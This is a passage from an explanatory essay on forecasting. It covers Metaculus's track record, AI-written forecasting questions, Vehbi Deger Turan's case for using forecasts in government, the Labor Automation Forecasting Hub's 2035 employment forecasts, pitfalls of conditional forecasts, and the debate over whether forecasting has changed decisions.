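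The numerical forecasts beat their baseline by much more, and the reviewers put the probability that luck explained it below 0.1%. But the baseline was very easy to beat, because it spread its probability evenly over the whole range a question allowed, including values hardly anybody would take seriously. Mühlbacher also acknowledged in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical questions it got most wrong. The more elaborate Metaculus Prediction made this overconfidence worse by pushing forecasts towards the extremes.

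These results are hard to apply to the AGI dates. Many of the questions were about funding, laws or company strategy, and the reviewers warned that a good record on those doesn't guarantee a good forecast of AGI. Metaculus was also assessing its own product. When a reader asked for the data and code so that others could reproduce the review, Mühlbacher pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger, untidy project.

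Later forecasts add only a little evidence. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. None did, but that was easy to predict with two months left. A harder question is what the highest score before 2027 will be on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The forecast was 91.4% in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, and 96.5% in the second half of the year. By then, forecasters saw only a 25% chance of a score below 94.4%, so they had come to think the March figure was too low.

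### Questions written by AI

If human attention limits the number of useful questions, AI could help by writing them as well as answering them. In January 2026 Mühlbacher, by then at the company FutureSearch, and four colleagues tested this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI agents 2,500 starting texts, mostly news articles, and the agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked whether each question was worth asking, whether it was clearly worded, and whether a machine could find the answer. The team kept only drafts with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

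A human expert checked 100 of these questions after their deadlines and found three that should have been annulled. With a standard correction for the small sample, the team estimated that about 4% of the questions were unusable. It estimated that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

The evidence that AI writes cleaner questions is weaker than it appears from those two percentages. The 95% interval around the 4% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it includes the Metaculus rate. Other experts who read 149 of the questions before they resolved rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting. All the AI-written questions were due to resolve within about three months, while some Metaculus questions stay open for decades, which leaves much more time for events their wording didn't anticipate.

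The AI-written questions seem to measure forecasting skill. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on them, where lower is better, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI agents also resolved the questions, with an estimated error rate of about 5%, while a person needed an average of 13 minutes per question. The agents' main weakness was spotting bad questions, as they caught only one of the three that the expert would have annulled. Nearly all the questions were about current affairs, such as court cases, regulation and wars, so the experiment didn't test whether AI could write a better definition of AGI than the ones from 2020.

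## Turan's case for forecasts in government, and the labor forecasts as a test

Turan thinks getting forecasts used is a bigger problem than making them accurate. In 2024, Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that tournaments had already shown that crowds can put good probabilities on world events, yet few governments or companies used forecasts routinely. Turan's explanation was that researchers had concentrated on accuracy and had seldom asked what anybody would do with the forecasts.

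*Collaborative Intelligence*, a December 2024 policy memo that Turan co-wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, applies this complaint to the forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies paid for in the 2010s. The organisers chose questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. Turan and the co-authors proposed that the officials who would use the forecasts should help write the questions, and that agencies should later review how the forecasts had affected decisions. They conceded that earlier attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis had failed largely because of internal politics, which better questions may not fix.

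Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made a similar point at a conference in June 2026, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). He said researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from what policymakers want to know.

### Turan's remedies

Turan's main remedy is the conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. A philanthropist with $50 million for reducing microplastics could ask for a forecast under each of several spending plans. If the forecasts differ a lot, the choice of plan matters. Turan would ask such questions even about plans that are unlikely to happen, such as two ways for San Francisco to spend $70 million on public transport. Pro Forecasters would earn no score on a plan that never happens, but Turan suggested telling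 them that their answers would help somebody allocate money.

Some outcomes are too far off for forecasts of them to help an official much. For these, Turan proposed forecasting a short-term proxy and how well it predicts the outcome. A city that wants less homelessness in ten years might ask how many evictions there will be next year and how closely evictions predict later homelessness. Turan hoped for small sites, each devoted to a single goal, where staff could group such questions and see which answers would most change the overall outlook.

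Forecasters also have to explain their forecasts. While in Taiwan for a conference, Turan discussed a Metaculus question about whether China would threaten the island's electricity grid as part of an invasion. The forecast had just jumped from 30% to 40%, and nobody had left a comment. Someone working on the problem for the Taiwanese government told Turan they couldn't take the change into account without knowing the reason. A jump caused by Chinese naval movements would call for a different response from one caused by news of a weakness in the grid. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, which Turan reviewed in draft, argues that forecasters' reasons are often worth more than their final numbers.

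### The public, the policymakers and the experts

Turan would divide policymaking among three groups. The public says what it wants, policymakers say what they could do, and experts estimate what each option would lead to. Turan has worked on the public's part since before joining Metaculus, most recently with Talk to the City, and came to distrust the popular method of looking for statements that everyone can support.

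Turan calls the result the "consensus illusion". In one set of residents' opinions, everybody seemed to want more bike lanes. But an official who asks an AI model which street should get one will get the answer that people never agreed on a street and don't want any particular street narrowed. The call for more bike lanes has wide support because it leaves out what people disagree about. Turan would rather have AI describe the conflicting views accurately and find the factual question they depend on, which forecasters could then work on.

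Labels can hide disagreement too. Turan recalled research that asked people how many immigrants they would admit by mistake to avoid turning away one who deserved to come. Some people who called themselves liberal said five, and others said 300.

The three jobs are harder to separate than Turan's scheme suggests, because somebody has to choose which outcomes the experts estimate. The same plan can look good in a forecast of wages and bad in a forecast of employment.

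Bots could make the experts' part much cheaper. Turan was excited that a bot can write a long explanation of its forecast for a few cents, but was afraid of explanations that seem right and are too hard to check. People already sign contracts in legal language they can't follow, and have to trust someone else's reading. Now that the best bots forecast about as well as the Pros, officials will have more reason to defer to the bots. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that part of the value of forecasting comes from experts and decision makers thinking a problem through together, and that officials lose this even when the bot is right.

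Labenz asked Turan what would happen if everyone relied on the same few AI forecasters and they all failed at once, as when a fault at the security company CrowdStrike had just disrupted computers around the world. Turan answered that forecasting should be decentralized, with many groups running their own platforms and trying different methods. He said it would be a success if somebody else built a more reliable system than Metaculus's. Decentralization would help less if all the platforms ran on the same few language models.

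Most of this argument is about government in general. In 2024 Turan mentioned AI as one cause among several, along with climate change and nuclear risk, and disagreed with people who wanted Metaculus to work only on long-term threats to human survival. Turan thought forecasters would learn how to be useful on the larger problems by working on short-term ones such as homelessness. Turan hoped to begin with cities and labor unions, and didn't expect national governments to adopt forecasting straight away.

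By 2026 Turan was talking more about AI, mainly its effects on society. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed forecasting as "epistemic infrastructure". The idea is that AI speeds up change, so governments need a way to form accurate beliefs about the future and revise them quickly. MATS's *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, a page for people seeking Turan as a research mentor, lists labor unions and the spread of AI among the areas Turan finds most exciting.

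### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus launched the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in April 2026, with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation as partners. The website publishes forecasts about US jobs, pay and education up to 2035, and is meant for policymakers, educators, employers and people planning careers. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* thanks 33 people for their advice, including officials from state college systems and the European Commission. This is close to what Turan's memo recommended, though advising on a website is a smaller role than writing the questions.

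The forecasts come from a tournament with 93 questions, counting each occupation and each year separately. Anyone can enter, and five Pro Forecasters have to give their reasons. Metaculus offers $35,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for comments, which it judges on their reasoning, not their accuracy.

In the first round, forecasters expected total employment to be about 3% lower in 2035. The government's Bureau of Labor Statistics most recently projected growth of about 3% over roughly the same period. Metaculus published the first-round figures in the table below. The December figures come from the statistics page of its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, and the averages for groups of occupations are calculated from that page.

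| Forecast for 2035 | First round | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment, compared with 2025 | about −3% | −2.2% |
| Employment in the "most AI-exposed" occupations | −17.2% | −9.6% |
| Employment in the "least AI-exposed" occupations | +4.6% | +6.9% |
| Average working week | 34 hours | 36.5 hours |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 10.5% |
| Community college and trade school awards | +26% | +9.6% |

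Nearly all the forecasts have become less dramatic. Forecasters may have changed their minds, or the people who joined later may have been less worried from the start. The main Hub page still showed −4% for total employment in early December. With 61 people answering that question, the forecast is unlikely to have moved so far in a day, so one of the two figures is probably out of date.

The "exposed" labels are misleading. Metaculus compares the three occupations that forecasters expect to do worst with the three they expect to do best, so the gap between the groups is bound to look large. It doesn't sort the occupations by an outside measure of what AI can do. In December the bottom three were software developers (−10.4%), financial specialists and sales representatives. Registered nurses led the top three, at +11.8%.

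The forecasts sometimes differ from outside measures of AI exposure. Researchers rate teaching as highly exposed to AI, but forecasters expect only a 3% fall because they think parents will want a human in the classroom. Warehouse work gets a low exposure rating because it is physical, but forecasters expect robots to take over more of it by 2035. These explanations are more useful than the percentages alone to a college deciding which courses to offer.

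Forecasters also expect median hourly pay for software developers to rise by about 10% while the number of developers falls by about as much. Part of the pay increase could come from companies cutting mostly junior jobs, which would push up the median even if nobody got a raise.

There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. The middle half of the forecast for total employment runs from an 11.3% fall to a 4.5% rise, so forecasters see more than a one-in-four chance that employment will grow faster than the government projects. Among the Pros, Ľuboš Saloky expects a fall of roughly 11%, after counting people who give up looking for work, while Patrick Molgaard expects slower change and points out that jobs in photographic processing took five years to halve after the technology became obsolete.

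The crowd is also small. The statistics page gives a median of 27 forecasters per question, but the counts it lists range from 25 to 63, with a median of 38.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

Metaculus uses the official projection as a rough guide to a future with little AI. It also asks forecasters what would happen if progress on AI benchmarks stalled at about the 2026 level. Their median forecast is that employment would be 0.7% higher in 2035. That is 2.9 percentage points above their ordinary forecast, and covers a little over half of the gap between that forecast and the government's. The rest of the gap could come from AI that already exists, or from something unrelated to AI. The comparison between the forecasters' two answers is rough, because 48 people answered one question and 61 the other. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same group of Pros.

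Economists are less worried about jobs over the next few years. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That fall is about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

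The survey also described a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the experts expected the share to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Hub's, which cover only employed people and end in 2035.

The most useful finding for Turan's purposes may be that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress alone would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

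Karger and colleagues also asked respondents how six policies would change economic growth and the share of people in the labor force. The Hub has no questions about the effects of policies, though Turan put that remedy first. Its conditional questions cover what happens if the economy grows or AI stalls, neither of which a state education department can control. The Hub does publish forecasters' reasons, as Turan wanted.

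Metaculus had come closer in 2023, before Turan arrived, at a workshop on AI risk with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. About 20 participants made forecasts that depended on possible US policies. They put the chance that there would be more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative.

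### Why these forecasts are hard to test

Nobody will know for about a decade how good the 2035 forecasts are. Metaculus will award $20,000 for them in 2036, or about $500 for each of the 39 questions, shared among the forecasters who did well. That is a weak incentive to keep a forecast up to date for ten years.

Fourteen questions cover 2027 and will provide some earlier evidence. But the median forecast is that total employment in 2027 will be the same as in 2025, so if it proves right, a forecaster who ignored AI could be just as accurate.

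*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates a further problem with conditional forecasts. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A forecaster would then be right to expect a worse economy if the Democrats win, even if their victory did no harm.

The same thing can happen with a jobs policy. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession, and that unemployment will be 8% with a recession and 4% without one. A retraining programme would lower unemployment by half a percentage point in either case. The government would introduce it in 80% of recessions but only 20% of years without one.

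- If the programme goes ahead, there is an 80% chance of a recession, and expected unemployment is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 6.7%.
- If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance of a recession, and expected unemployment is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8%.

Both forecasts are correct, but an official who compared them would conclude that a helpful programme adds 1.9 points to unemployment. The Hub's question about stalled AI could mislead in the same way. AI progress might stall because investment collapsed, and the collapse would itself eliminate jobs.

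One solution is to ask for separate forecasts with and without a recession. Ten such yes-or-no complications would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast. Alexander suggests that AI could forecast them, and reports that at least one company is trying something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A government can't rerun a retraining programme in this way, but it could first try the programme in some randomly chosen towns.

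### Whether forecasts have changed decisions

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued against funding the field. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to give, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Metaculus still receives millions of dollars a year. The forecaster contrasts forecasting with charities that can point to fewer malaria deaths, and sees little sign of a case where "this forecasting happened, and now we have made demonstrably better decisions". A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* had also called Metaculus's visible usefulness to important decision makers underwhelming for the money, but allowed that it might have some private influence.

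Replies to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* defended forecasting mainly by citing its private influence. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that its work had informed leading AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards and had reached senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. Someone from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, said it had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. The same person agreed that forecasting had probably received too much funding, most of it for platforms and research, but would still spend hundreds of thousands of dollars maintaining core platforms such as Metaculus.

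These replies are evidence that governments and AI companies ask for forecasts. As another commenter objected, they don't show what anyone did differently because of the forecasts, or whether the outcomes were better.

The institute did give one example that outsiders can partly check. Its forecasters had predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later offered grants for better benchmarks. The institute's chief executive said the funder had told the institute that the forecasts contributed to the decision, and the public call for proposals cites the tournament. But Coefficient Giving is a major funder of forecasting, so this isn't much evidence that forecasts can persuade a sceptical government department.

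Turan's examples are mostly about individuals. In January 2020 Metaculus forecasters expected more than 100,000 people to catch the new coronavirus, and Turan remembered reading about someone who made investments because of that forecast. A user in Ukraine wrote that they had moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February 2022, eleven days before Russia invaded, entirely because of Metaculus. Turan also said that Metaculus had informed how hospitals allocated resources during the pandemic, but didn't name a hospital or describe a decision.

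If a government committed in advance to act on forecasts, everyone could see which forecast had led to which decision. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes this for regulating AI companies. An outside body would run several AI forecasting systems with access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. It would still be hard to judge whether the decision was right, because if regulators blocked a model and no disaster followed, the forecast might have been wrong or the block might have worked.
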